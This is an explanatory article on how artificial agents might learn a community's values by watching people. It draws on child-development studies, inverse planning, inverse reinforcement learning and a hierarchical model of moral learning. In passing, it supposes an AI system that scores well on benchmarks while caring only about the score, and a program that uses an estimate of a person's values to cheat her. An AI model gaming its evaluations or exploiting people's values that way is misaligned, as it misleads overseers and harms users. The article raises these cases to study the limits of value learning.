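# How artificial agents could learn a culture's values by observing people

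## What it means to pass values on by observation

Learning values by observation means coming to care about what the people around you care about, mainly by watching what they do. Parents explain some rules, but children pick up many others without being told. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long studied how this happens in humans. Some computer scientists now ask whether an artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions, could learn a community's values in the same way.

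In *Give as I give*, Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016) studied how watching a parent share affects children's giving, with 154 parent-child pairs in rural southeast India and 163 in Boston. The children were aged three to eight. Some watched their parent divide ten sweets, either generously (giving nine and keeping one) or stingily (giving one and keeping nine). Each child then got ten sweets and decided how many to give, behind a screen that hid the choice from everyone. In India, children who had watched a generous parent gave more than children who had not seen their parent's choice. In Boston, a generous parent made no difference. A stingy parent lowered the children's giving in both places.

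Suppose that a month later a classmate forgets her lunch, and the girl breaks her own bread in two to share it, though nobody has shown her this. If the afternoon with the sweets influenced her, she learned something more general than how to divide sweets. Blake and colleagues did not test that, because each child faced nearly the same task as the parent, straight afterwards.

*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 88 studies with 25,354 participants and found that watching someone help others made people more helpful, by an average of a little under half a standard deviation. The effect held across types of helping and recipients, though its size varied between societies. It was larger when the helper was rewarded, so some watchers may have learned only that helping brings rewards.

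Some children are generous without having learned it from a demonstration. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, found that toddlers, at an age soon after sharing first appears, showed more happiness after giving than after receiving. The girl may have liked giving all along, in which case her mother's example perhaps taught her how much to give and to whom.

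### The basic terms

A value is something an agent treats as worth pursuing for its own sake and that guides its choices across many situations. A girl who values generosity should share bread as well as sweets, in private as well as in company. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from research on value-aware software, under which the interpretation of a value also depends on context. For example, fairness may mean equal shares at one meal and a larger share for the hungriest person at another.

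A norm is a shared rule about what one should do, which people usually uphold by approval and punishment. Someone can obey a norm for years without valuing anything it protects. Norms cover far more than morality. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples such as how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Unlike a taste, a norm sets a standard of right and wrong conduct that, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applies beyond the situation at hand.

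Culture here means the values, norms and practices that members of a group share and learn from one another. Researchers on cultural evolution often define it more broadly to include all socially learned information, such as languages and technical skills. Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviour, knowledge or values from one individual to another by learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists parents, other adults and peers as its sources, and notes that people copy selectively, for instance by favouring prestigious individuals or whatever most of their group does.

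Social learning is the broader term and covers any learning helped by observing or interacting with others. A boy who follows his sister to a stream and finds out for himself that the stones are slippery has learned socially, although she passed nothing on to him.

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes. Helping means acting so that another agent reaches its goal. Altruistic behaviour is helping or giving that involves personal sacrifice. The gift of nine sweets fits this definition better than pointing out a dropped glove does.

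### Copying an action, a result or a goal

The girl could learn from watching her mother in three ways. She might imitate her mother by copying her movements, picking up sweets one by one with the same hand and putting them in the same place. She might instead reproduce the outcome, nine sweets there and one here, by tipping the whole pile over and taking one back. Psychologists call this emulation. Or she might work out her mother's goal, say that another child should have something nice. This is goal inference, part of a larger ability called mentalising, which means explaining behaviour by the goals, beliefs and preferences behind it.

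The categories are hard to separate in practice. A child who reproduces a result may have understood the goal, or may only have seen the end state and wanted it too. For this reason, *The direct perception hypothesis* calls the role of goal understanding in emulation controversial. Learners may also infer physical causes, which *What's Special about Human Imitation* lists with intentions as unobservable things that can guide them.

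Copying without understanding can be useful. Humans tend to copy even the steps of a procedure that plainly don't help achieve its goal, a habit known as over-imitation. *Culture and Cognitive Science* (2022), also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports an influential hypothesis that this habit lets groups keep complex traditions whose benefits none of their members could explain. Other researchers think it is ordinary social learning carried too far. Either way, the girl at lunch has no sweets and no pile to divide, so a copied movement is of little use to her, but an inferred goal still applies.

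The inference can go wrong because behaviour alone seldom shows why someone acted. It very likely did go wrong in the experiment with the sweets, where the generous parents gave nine because the experimenters had privately asked them to. A child who concluded "my mother wants others to have plenty" had a sensible explanation of what she saw, but it was wrong about why her mother gave so many that time.

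### Rewards and policies

Computer scientists use the terms "reward function" and "policy" to distinguish what someone is after from what they do. A reward function gives each situation a number for how much the agent values it. For the girl, a situation in which both children have eaten might score higher than one in which only she has. A policy gives the probability that an agent will take each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, sees how much reward follows, and gradually settles on a policy that earns a lot of it.

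Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to estimate the reward function that would explain it. An imitator copies a policy, and a policy learned from sweets may be no use for bread. A learner with the right reward function can work out a new policy for bread. But many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, as with the mother who seemed generous but was really complying.

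A reward function also covers more than values. Hunger, tiredness and the fear of a scolding all affect how good a situation is for someone, but people would not call them values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues get closer to the everyday idea by scoring each value separately and describing a person's value system as the weights that person puts on the scores. Two people can agree on what safety and speed mean on the road and still choose different routes because they weight the two differently.

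### Four steps from watching to acting

For a value to pass from a community to a newcomer by observation, four things have to happen.

1. The learner infers what one person wants. From her mother's gift the girl concludes that her mother wants other children to have sweets.
2. The learner infers what a group shares. One generous mother might be an eccentric, so the girl needs to see other people, and to notice when they give and when they don't.
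3. The learner adopts the value. Adoption is the step by which a value the learner has inferred in others comes to guide its own choices.
4. The learner acts on the value in new situations, such as the one with the forgotten lunch.

Learning a group's values takes more than averaging the values of its members. The learner has to find out whom a rule covers as well as what it forbids. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, gives the example of the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from outsiders. An observer who saw the Mbuti only among themselves could watch for years, understand every individual correctly, and still infer too broad a rule against stealing.

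The order of the steps is not fixed. A small child may adopt a parent's value long before she knows whether the neighbours share it. And someone who does what most people do can arrive at the right behaviour without inferring anyone's goals.

Machine-learning research has tended to concentrate on inferring people's values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a framework, by Liscio and colleagues, that first identifies the values relevant to a decision, then estimates how much each person cares about them, and finally combines the estimates across people. The result is a description of what the group values, but nothing in those stages makes the system adopt those values.

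### Knowing a value and holding it

In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly distinguishes knowing a rule from two ways of following it. His example of knowing is a scholar of ancient Greece who knows every rule of social life in Sparta but feels no pull to live by any of them. A driver who loves speed but keeps to the limit for fear of a fine follows an incentivised norm, and she speeds up where there are no police. Someone who has internalised a norm follows it for its own sake, and changes in reward or punishment affect her much less. Kelly adds that people can also set rules for themselves on reflection, as when someone decides to stop drinking, and he suspects that this involves different psychological mechanisms.

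Children show the gap between knowing a value and holding it. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four stickers each to children aged three to eight. Some could share theirs with another child, while others only said how many they should share. Children of every age said that they and others should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so.

Smith and colleagues tested other explanations. The younger children did not think that the rule applied only to other people, and they did not expect others to be selfish. Weak self-control did not explain the difference either. In a second study, three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. If they had meant to share and then given in to temptation, they would probably have predicted that they would share. The researchers conclude that even three-year-olds know the norm,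 and that children give it more weight as they get older when sharing means giving something up, which would make adopting a norm a matter of degree.

The same distinction applies to machines. A program can store an estimate of someone's reward function as a fact about that person and use it to predict her next move or to cheat her. It holds the value only when the estimate shapes what the program itself chooses to pursue. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* makes nearly the same distinction for humans. In its account, internalised norms become part of a person's utility function, the near equivalent in economics of a reward function.

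Engineers can design an agent to serve a person's values from the outset. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot both earn reward according to the human's reward function. The robot doesn't know that function at first, so it has a strong reason to learn it. But because the robot already serves the human's goals, we can learn little from its success about how a learner might come to adopt a value it was free to ignore. Older work on software agents treated adoption as a process in its own right. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes a scheme that turns norms into new goals for the agent, with a stage at which the agent can reject a norm that conflicts with others or is too burdensome.

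The natural way for an observer to tell the two apart is to take away the audience and the incentives, increase the sacrifice involved, change the situation, and see whether the behaviour continues. This test is good but imperfect. *How we learn social norms* includes among the possible forms of internalisation a stored default that people fall back on when unsure. Such a default could lead someone to keep sharing in private for quite a while without caring much about sharing.

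### Why anyone wants machines to do this

An artificial agent that works among people will meet situations its makers did not foresee, in communities that disagree about what is right. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* that this makes a universal moral code difficult or even impossible to write. They propose that a machine should instead learn values from the people around it, as a child does. Learning from behaviour would also let the machine keep up when a community's values change.

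There are three main alternatives to learning values by observation. Designers can write the values down as explicit rules, which others can read and dispute, but they may misstate what they meant. They can also train the system on human ratings, where people compare pairs of outputs or behaviours and the system fits a reward function to their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that rewards learned this way generally have no explicit link to any particular value. Finally, the system can learn from text, which contains a great deal of what people have said about right and wrong.

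The sticker study shows why it matters which of these a designer picks. A machine that learned from what the four-year-olds said would split the stickers equally, while one that learned from what they did would keep most of them. Observation reveals the values people act on, including the ones they are not proud of, and someone still has to decide whether a machine should have those values or the ones people say they hold.

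### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of inference can show what a learner could conclude about a person or a group from their behaviour, assuming, for example, that people choose actions that serve their goals. Whether any child or machine actually reasons that way is a separate empirical question.

Experiments can test whether infants and children understand a goal, for example by checking what a child does after watching someone try and fail to achieve it. They can also give evidence that the child has adopted the goal, if the child pursues it despite having to give something up, while unobserved, and with unfamiliar materials. A single session cannot show that the change lasts.

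Comparisons across societies can show whether children grow more like the adults of their own community. Cultural transmission would produce that pattern, but the pattern could also arise in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rival view that different surroundings bring out different values from dispositions all humans share. For example, a high risk of disease might favour collectivist norms without anyone learning them from others.

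Machine benchmarks measure whether a system identifies a goal or helps someone reach it, but a system could score highly while caring only about the score. In simulations, researchers can follow a behaviour as it spreads between agents and see exactly what changed inside each one, though they also wrote the rules under which it spread. Experiments with agents trained on human play can test whether an agent infers values from a real group and acts on them in new situations. However, the agent usually adopts those values because its designers tell it to pursue the reward function it has inferred.

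Language models are harder to classify. They learn from a vast record of what people say they value, and a model may describe a community's norms accurately without having adopted them, as a scholar of Sparta can. Asking it more questions about those norms will not settle whether it has adopted them. Testing how it chooses when it has an incentive to break them comes closer.

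## How a goal can be inferred from an action

A girl who watches her mother share sweets sees the act but has to guess the reason for it. Formal accounts of this guess start with a model that predicts what someone with a given goal would probably do. The observer then looks for the goal that best explains what she saw. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) expressed this idea mathematically in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and tested how well it matches people's judgments.

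### Running a model of choice backwards

The model assumes that people choose better actions more often, though not always. In symbols:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The left side is the probability of an action, given a goal. Utility is a number for how well the action serves someone with that goal, minus the action's drawbacks. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities, the observer calculates the right side for every available action and divides each result by the total. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action. Computer scientists call this formula a softmax.

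Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns the model round:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. An action is evidence for a goal only if that goal makes the action more likely than the rival goals do. A man who opens his umbrella in a downpour reveals little about his character, because nearly everyone would do the same.

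Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three lettered targets. They told participants that each dot was an alien heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each target was to be the goal. In some mazes, the dot walked around a wall even though a gap in it offered a shorter way to target B. The dot's latest steps fitted targets A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse planning explains this result because an alien heading for B would probably have used the gap.

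Across all 99 animations, the model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 when it allowed the goal to change on the way, and at 0.82 when it held the goal fixed. However, a crude rule that looked only at the dot's last step reached 0.96. This rule and the changing-goal model made similar predictions for most of the animations, so the evidence for inverse planning in this experiment comes largely from a few mazes like the one with the gap. The task was also easier than inferring goals in everyday life, because participants knew the dot had one of three goals. Someone watching a stranger give money away has to think of the possible motives herself.

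### What a cost reveals

The dot's detour was informative because walking takes effort. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2016) builds a general theory of everyday psychology on this point. It proposes that people assume, from a young age, that others choose goals and actions to get the most reward relative to costs such as effort. On this theory, the assumption lets observers work out what others want and know, how competent they are, and even whether they are friendly.

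If an observer knows how much effort each option takes, a person's choice can show how strong her preference is as well as which option she prefers. Suppose a woman climbs a steep hill to pick plums although there are apples at the bottom. If she is choosing sensibly, plums must be worth more to her than apples by at least the effort of the climb. If she takes the apples instead, she may still like plums better, but by less than the effort of the climb.

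The observer also has to know how hard the action is for the person doing it. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that observers consider both what is the same for everyone and what differs from person to person. The hill is equally high for everyone, but climbing it is harder for someone with a bad knee, so her climb reveals more about how much she wants the plums.

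### Helping as a stake in someone else's utility

Targets in a maze and plums on a hill are things people want for themselves. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to situations with several agents, where one may help another up a hill or get in the way. The standard way to model such social goals is to put the other person's utility inside the actor's own:

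actor's utility = w × other's gain − own cost

The weight w measures how much the actor cares about the other person. It is zero for a selfish actor, positive for a caring one, and negative for one who wants the other person to fail.

In the account by Ullman and colleagues, the actor chooses actions based on a model of the other agents present, so the observer has to consider what the actor thought the other person wanted. A man who carries a stranger's suitcase up the stairs when she was on her way down doesn't help her, but he may care just as much as someone who carried it the right way.

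In a simple case, a girl watches an older boy who could help a small child carry a bucket of water. Helping lowers the boy's utility by 1 and raises the child's by 3. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. The girl considers two possibilities, that the boy is selfish (w = 0) or caring (w = 0.5), and at first she thinks them equally likely. She assumes that β is 1.

- For a selfish boy, helping has a utility of 0 × 3 − 1 = −1. The chance that he helps is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)), or 0.27.
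- For a caring boy, helping has a utility of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The chance that he helps is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0)), or 0.62.

If the boy helps, the girl's belief that he is caring rises from 0.50 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.27), which is 0.70. Each further act of help multiplies the odds that he is caring by about 2.3, provided he makes a fresh choice each time. After three acts, the odds are about 12 to 1.

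| What the girl sees | Chance if selfish | Chance if caring | Her belief that he is caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| He helps once, at a cost of 1 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| He helps three times, at a cost of 1 each time | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| He helps once, at no cost | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| He refuses once, when helping costs 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| He refuses once, when helping is free | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

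Help that takes no effort is weaker evidence that a boy cares, because a selfish boy has no reason to avoid it. Refusing to help counts against a boy more when helping would have taken no effort. In this model, a single act of help cannot raise the girl's belief that the boy cares above 0.82, however much effort it takes, because help that takes great effort is unlikely from either a caring or a selfish boy and begins to look like a mistake.

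The result depends heavily on β. If the girl thinks the boy almost always does what suits him best and sets β at 5, one act of help raises her probability to 0.99. If she thinks he acts nearly at random and sets β at 0.1, it raises her probability only to 0.52. She also cannot infer β from his behaviour separately from his utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities of his actions unchanged.

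She has also considered only two explanations. Suppose a teacher is watching, and the boy doesn't care about the child but values the teacher's praise at 1.5. Helping then has a utility of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for him, the same as for the caring boy. However long the girl watches him carry buckets in front of the teacher, she can't learn whether he cares about the child or wants praise. If the teacher leaves, the praise-seeker's chance of helping falls to 0.27, while the caring boy's stays at 0.62.

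### From single acts to sequences

Most of what people do takes many steps, and a step is often valuable only for what it leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same inversion to sequences of actions. The utility of an action becomes its immediate reward plus the value of the situations likely to follow, with later rewards counting for somewhat less at a rate called the discount factor. The learner looks for a reward function that would make the whole observed sequence likely.

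In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using the method to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to achieve. Baker and colleagues treat inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning as two names for much the same idea.

Economists arrived at very similar mathematics in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that the softmax is the same as the logit formula economists use to infer preferences from choices. But the two fields often explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, people always choose the best action, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. For example, the boy may have walked past the bucket because his shoulder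 hurt. Others treat the randomness as error. If a caring boy fails to help 38% of the time, the formula fits whether he has good reasons or is making mistakes.

The method works on a large scale when the purpose is clear. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

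A learned reward can also remain useful after a change that makes imitation fail. Rawat and Rust report an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A version trained to imitate failed completely, while a version that had learned a suitable reward function developed a new crawling gait.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The simplest of these functions gives every situation a reward of zero, which makes whatever the person did as good as any other action.

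The softmax disposes of that answer, because someone with nothing to gain would act more or less at random. Other answers remain. Take any reward function and add a bonus for entering certain situations, then charge the bonus back when the person leaves them, adjusting for the discount factor. Over a long sequence these payments cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the person started, so the best course of action stays the same. In symbols, the altered reward for taking action a in situation s is

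r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where h(s) is the bonus attached to situation s, γ is the discount factor and E[h(s′)] is the average bonus in the situation that follows. The function h can be anything at all.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that an expert's behaviour alone determines the reward function only up to such a bonus, even if the learner knows exactly how the world responds to each action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour also does not reveal changes to the reward that make no difference along any course the demonstrator would actually take. For example, watching someone who is never hungry cannot reveal what she would do for food.

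A learner that only needs to copy the demonstrator in the same surroundings doesn't have to distinguish between goals that explain the same behaviour, but the difference matters once the surroundings change. Suppose a girl turns left at a corner every morning because that road leads to the lane to her school. A learner could predict her route perfectly by assuming that she likes turning left and has a dislike of leaving the lane that cancels this out. Then roadworks turn the left-hand road into a dead end that never reaches the lane. The girl would now turn right, but the learner might predict that she turns left again and again, because she would get the reward for turning left without the penalty for leaving the lane. Rawat and Rust warn that a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a new situation.

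### When people fail to do what they want

In all of these cases, the observer knows how people turn their wants into actions and is uncertain only about what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) removed that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into actions and includes all of the person's biases. They first show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a chess player who loses every game could be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose.

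This ambiguity is worse than the earlier one because seeing the person in more situations may not resolve it. A reversed version of the caring boy would enjoy the effort of carrying buckets, be sorry when the child gains (w = −0.5), and tend to choose whatever he likes less (β = −1). Helping would have a utility of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for him, and his chance of helping would again be 0.62. He would be as likely to help as the caring boy at every level of effort, with or without the teacher.

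Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, is not enough to rule out the reversed boy. Most people would reject him as absurd, perhaps because he seems needlessly complicated. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

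Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. An explanation that people would accept has to specify human biases in detail, including how strong they are and when they apply. This second argument is weaker than the one about minus signs, because they offer it as a conjecture and the length of a program depends partly on the language it is written in. But the example of the reversed boy is enough to show that an observer cannot work out what someone wants just by choosing the simplest explanation.

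On their account, the observer needs a set of "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. She cannot get these from observation alone. People judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

People don't share all of the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This is a problem for a machine meant to learn a culture's values by observation, because it needs assumptions to interpret what people do, and the right ones may depend partly on the culture it is trying to learn.

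*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary bias can cause the same trouble. In the study, a user repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. The option will seem to her to succeed 60% of the time, and she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. The researchers prove that the observer can do no better than guess which of the two it is seeing, however long it watches.

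The proof assumes that the observer never sees how the choices turn out, which is a severe handicap. But a child who watches her uncle fish at the same spot every day can usually see whether he catches anything.

### What narrows the possibilities

Seeing the same person in different situations removes much of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that two environments can be enough to recover the reward function if they differ sufficiently in how actions lead to outcomes. The person must have the same rewards in both and follow the softmax rule. The roadworks provide a second environment for the girl at the corner, as does the teacher's departure for the boy with the bucket. A second environment doesn't rule out the reversed boy, because he doesn't follow the softmax rule.

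An observer can also create the variation herself. In the setting Biechy and colleagues study, the observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, keeps choosing it. But the method can fail to detect a simpler bias, because a user who overlooks some of her successes but correctly sees every failure reacts to the forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias is an open question.

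An observer who knows what a person wants may still be unable to predict what that person will do in a new setting, because the observer may not know what the person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of each on its current patients. Its designers then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two sets of beliefs about the role of blood pressure are consistent with everything the system has done so far, but they favour opposite treatments. In other cases, past behaviour rules out some choices, and the paper derives the exact condition for this.

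The observer can also work out the person's rewards if she already knows the reward of one action in every situation, how the world responds to actions, and how much the person cares about the future. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which giving up on a story was assumed to have a reward of zero. Similarly, the bucket calculation set the utility of doing nothing at 0.

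Rawat and Rust stress that a wrong assumption here can seriously distort the inference. Suppose the girl thinks carrying a bucket lowers the boy's utility by 1, when in fact it doesn't lower it at all. After three acts of help, she is 93% sure that he is caring, but she should be only 81% sure.

A third source of help is prior knowledge of how people think. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who found that modelling people's systematic irrationality can give better estimates of their rewards than treating them as perfectly rational. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a related idea to attention. Its method assumes a demonstrator chooses carefully about the things she is attending to and much less carefully about the rest. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that direct her attention to what she neglected.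 By the same reasoning, a boy who walks past the bucket without noticing the child has revealed almost nothing about how much he cares.

The learner cannot check its assumptions about how people choose just by seeing how well its model fits their behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that whenever a person has at least a small chance of taking each action, some reward function will explain their behaviour. If the assumptions are wrong, the method still produces a reward function, but it may not be the person's own. The learner can check its assumptions better by predicting behaviour in a situation it hasn't seen, or by asking the person.

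A learner does not always need to resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report that certain predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data. For example, the girl can predict that the boy will probably help again tomorrow if the teacher is there, whether he cares about the child or wants praise, but she cannot predict what he will do when nobody is watching, because that depends on his motive.

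## A model of learning what a group values

A girl who has worked out that one boy is caring still knows little about his village. She needs to see how other villagers behave, and towards whom, because most people treat a brother differently from a stranger. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this kind of learning. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which only infers what others want, the model also describes how the learner then sets her own values.

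### Whose welfare counts

The caring boy with the bucket gave some weight to the child's gain. The model extends this idea to any number of people:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × Rᵢ + γᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

Uᵢ is person i's utility, Rᵢ is that person's own welfare, and the sum runs over everyone else. γᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much i cares about other people in general, and αᵢⱼ measures how much i cares about a particular person j.

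A child can't learn a separate α for every pair of people, least of all for people she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore build α from six principles, most of them relationships that give one person a reason to care about another:

- Self: one's own welfare.
- Kin: one's family.
- In-group: people who share a group that the culture treats as important, such as a nation or a religion.
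- All people: everyone, whatever their relationship.
- Direct reciprocity: particular people one cooperates with, such as friends.
- Indirect reciprocity: members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends.

Everyone gives each principle a weight, and a person's weights add up to one. γ is 1 minus the weight on self. The other weights determine α:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢ(p) × fₚ(i, j)

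Here wᵢ(p) is the weight that i gives to principle p, and fₚ(i, j) is 1 if i and j have that relationship and 0 if they don't. The term φᵢⱼ is i's attachment to j, meaning any feeling for j that the principles don't account for.

Suppose a boy puts a weight of 0.5 on himself, 0.25 on kin, 0.15 on his in-group, 0.1 on all people and nothing on reciprocity. His sister is kin, in-group and a person, so her α is the sum of those three weights, 0.5. A neighbour in his in-group has an α of 0.25, and a stranger has 0.1. If helping lowers his own welfare by 1, he will tend to help his sister when she gains more than 2, the neighbour when she gains more than 4, and the stranger only when she gains more than 10. An observer who knows his weights can predict how he will treat people neither of them has met. In these terms, the Mbuti, who condemn theft from each other but accept theft from outsiders,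 put a high weight on the in-group and a low one on all people.

### From a few people to a whole group

The learner sees only choices and infers the weights from them using Bayes' rule and the formula for noisy choice. The model adds a second level by assuming that the weights of a group's members follow a bell curve around a group average. The learner doesn't know this average, so she has to infer it together with each member's weights. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model.

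A simpler case shows why the second level helps. Suppose a traveller knows that in some villages 80% of people share food with strangers, while in others only 20% do. She arrives in a village that is equally likely to be either kind, so she gives every villager a 50% chance of sharing. The first three villagers she meets all share. The village is now 98% likely to be a generous one, and the chance that a fourth villager, whom she has never seen, will share rises to 79%. If she had judged each person separately, that chance would have stayed at 50%. Her estimate for the village across the river doesn't change, because that village may be of the other kind.

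Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference in a simulated society of 20 agents, divided into two groups of ten, in which each agent had one relative. In some decisions, an agent could give up some welfare so that another agent gained more. In others, it chose which of two agents would receive a benefit. The amounts varied at random, so no two decisions were the same. The learner knew who was related and who belonged to which group, but it had to infer who had cooperative relationships. Most of the behaviour it saw came from its own family and group, as it would for a child.

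The researchers gave the learner 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations, and its estimates improved with more observations. It quickly inferred the weights of its family and group but remained very uncertain about the out-group. It also quickly identified the wider cooperative community, but it worked out which individuals cooperated with each other more slowly and less accurately. Even 500 observations averaged 25 per agent, though the learner saw far fewer from most outsiders.

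The simulated conditions favoured the learner. The agents chose according to the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, so it didn't have to account for bias or confusion. The learner also started with an assumption about how much members of a group differ from one another, whereas a real traveller wouldn't know how far she could generalise from three villagers. And because the two groups had similar values, the simulation doesn't show that the learner could discover differences between cultures' values. Its poor knowledge of the out-group would do the most harm when such differences exist.

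Evidence suggests that people infer individual weights in roughly this way. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 83 students watch four computer-controlled characters choose between ways of dividing payoffs with another player. One character chose to benefit both players, one to benefit itself, one to come out ahead, and one always chose to lose. The students then predicted what each character would do in new choices. A Bayesian model that tracked graded weights on the two players' payoffs matched their predictions much better than models that lacked either memory or learning. It also beat more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few types, such as selfish and competitive.

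This experiment had no groups, so it doesn't show whether people also use what they learn about one person to judge another, as the traveller did. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used hierarchical inference to estimate real people's values from their answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, but it didn't test how an observer learns those values.

### Adopting the values of people one cares about

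Once the learner has inferred other people's weights, she has to settle on her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that she has preferences about which values to hold, which they call meta-values. One of these is external alignment, the wish to share the values of the people she values. She picks the weights w that maximise

−Σᵢ aᵢ × Σₚ (w(p) − wᵢ(p))²

Here aᵢ is how much she currently values person i, and wᵢ(p) is her estimate of that person's weight on principle p. The inner sum measures how far her weights are from person i's, and this distance counts more when she values that person more.

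If the attachments stay fixed, the best choice for each principle is an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how much the learner values them:

w(p) = Σᵢ aᵢ × wᵢ(p) / Σᵢ aᵢ

Suppose a learner's caregiver has an in-group weight of 0.6, and nine other people each have a weight of 0.2. The learner values each of the nine at 0.1. If she values the caregiver at 1, her own in-group weight settles at (0.6 + 9 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.41. If she values the caregiver at 5, it settles at 0.54. Counting all ten people equally would give 0.24.

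In the full model, whom the learner cares about changes as her values change. Suppose all ten people belong to her group, and at first she values only the caregiver, at 1. She begins by copying the caregiver's in-group weight of 0.6. With that weight, she also cares about the nine others, and their lower weights pull hers down to 0.29. Now she cares about them less, so her weight rises to 0.33, and after a few more rounds it settles at 0.32. A child who starts out loving one person can thus end up with values that reflect a whole community.

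When the researchers gave each of the 20 agents a young learner to care for, learners with strong attachments took on their caregiver's values almost unchanged, while those with weak attachments ended up close to their group's average. External alignment can therefore pass values on, but it tends to blend them, and it can't produce a value that nobody in the society holds.

Learning values from other people can spread a rare value quickly if many people admire someone who holds it. In another simulation, the researchers introduced a moral exemplar, an admired figure who cared about everyone, into a society that cared mainly about family and group. Values shifted within one generation, and they shifted more when the exemplar influenced 75% of agents than when it influenced 25%. The change lasted, but it grew only if the exemplar went on influencing later generations, as a saint might through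 stories. The researchers note that a demagogue could narrow people's values in the same way.

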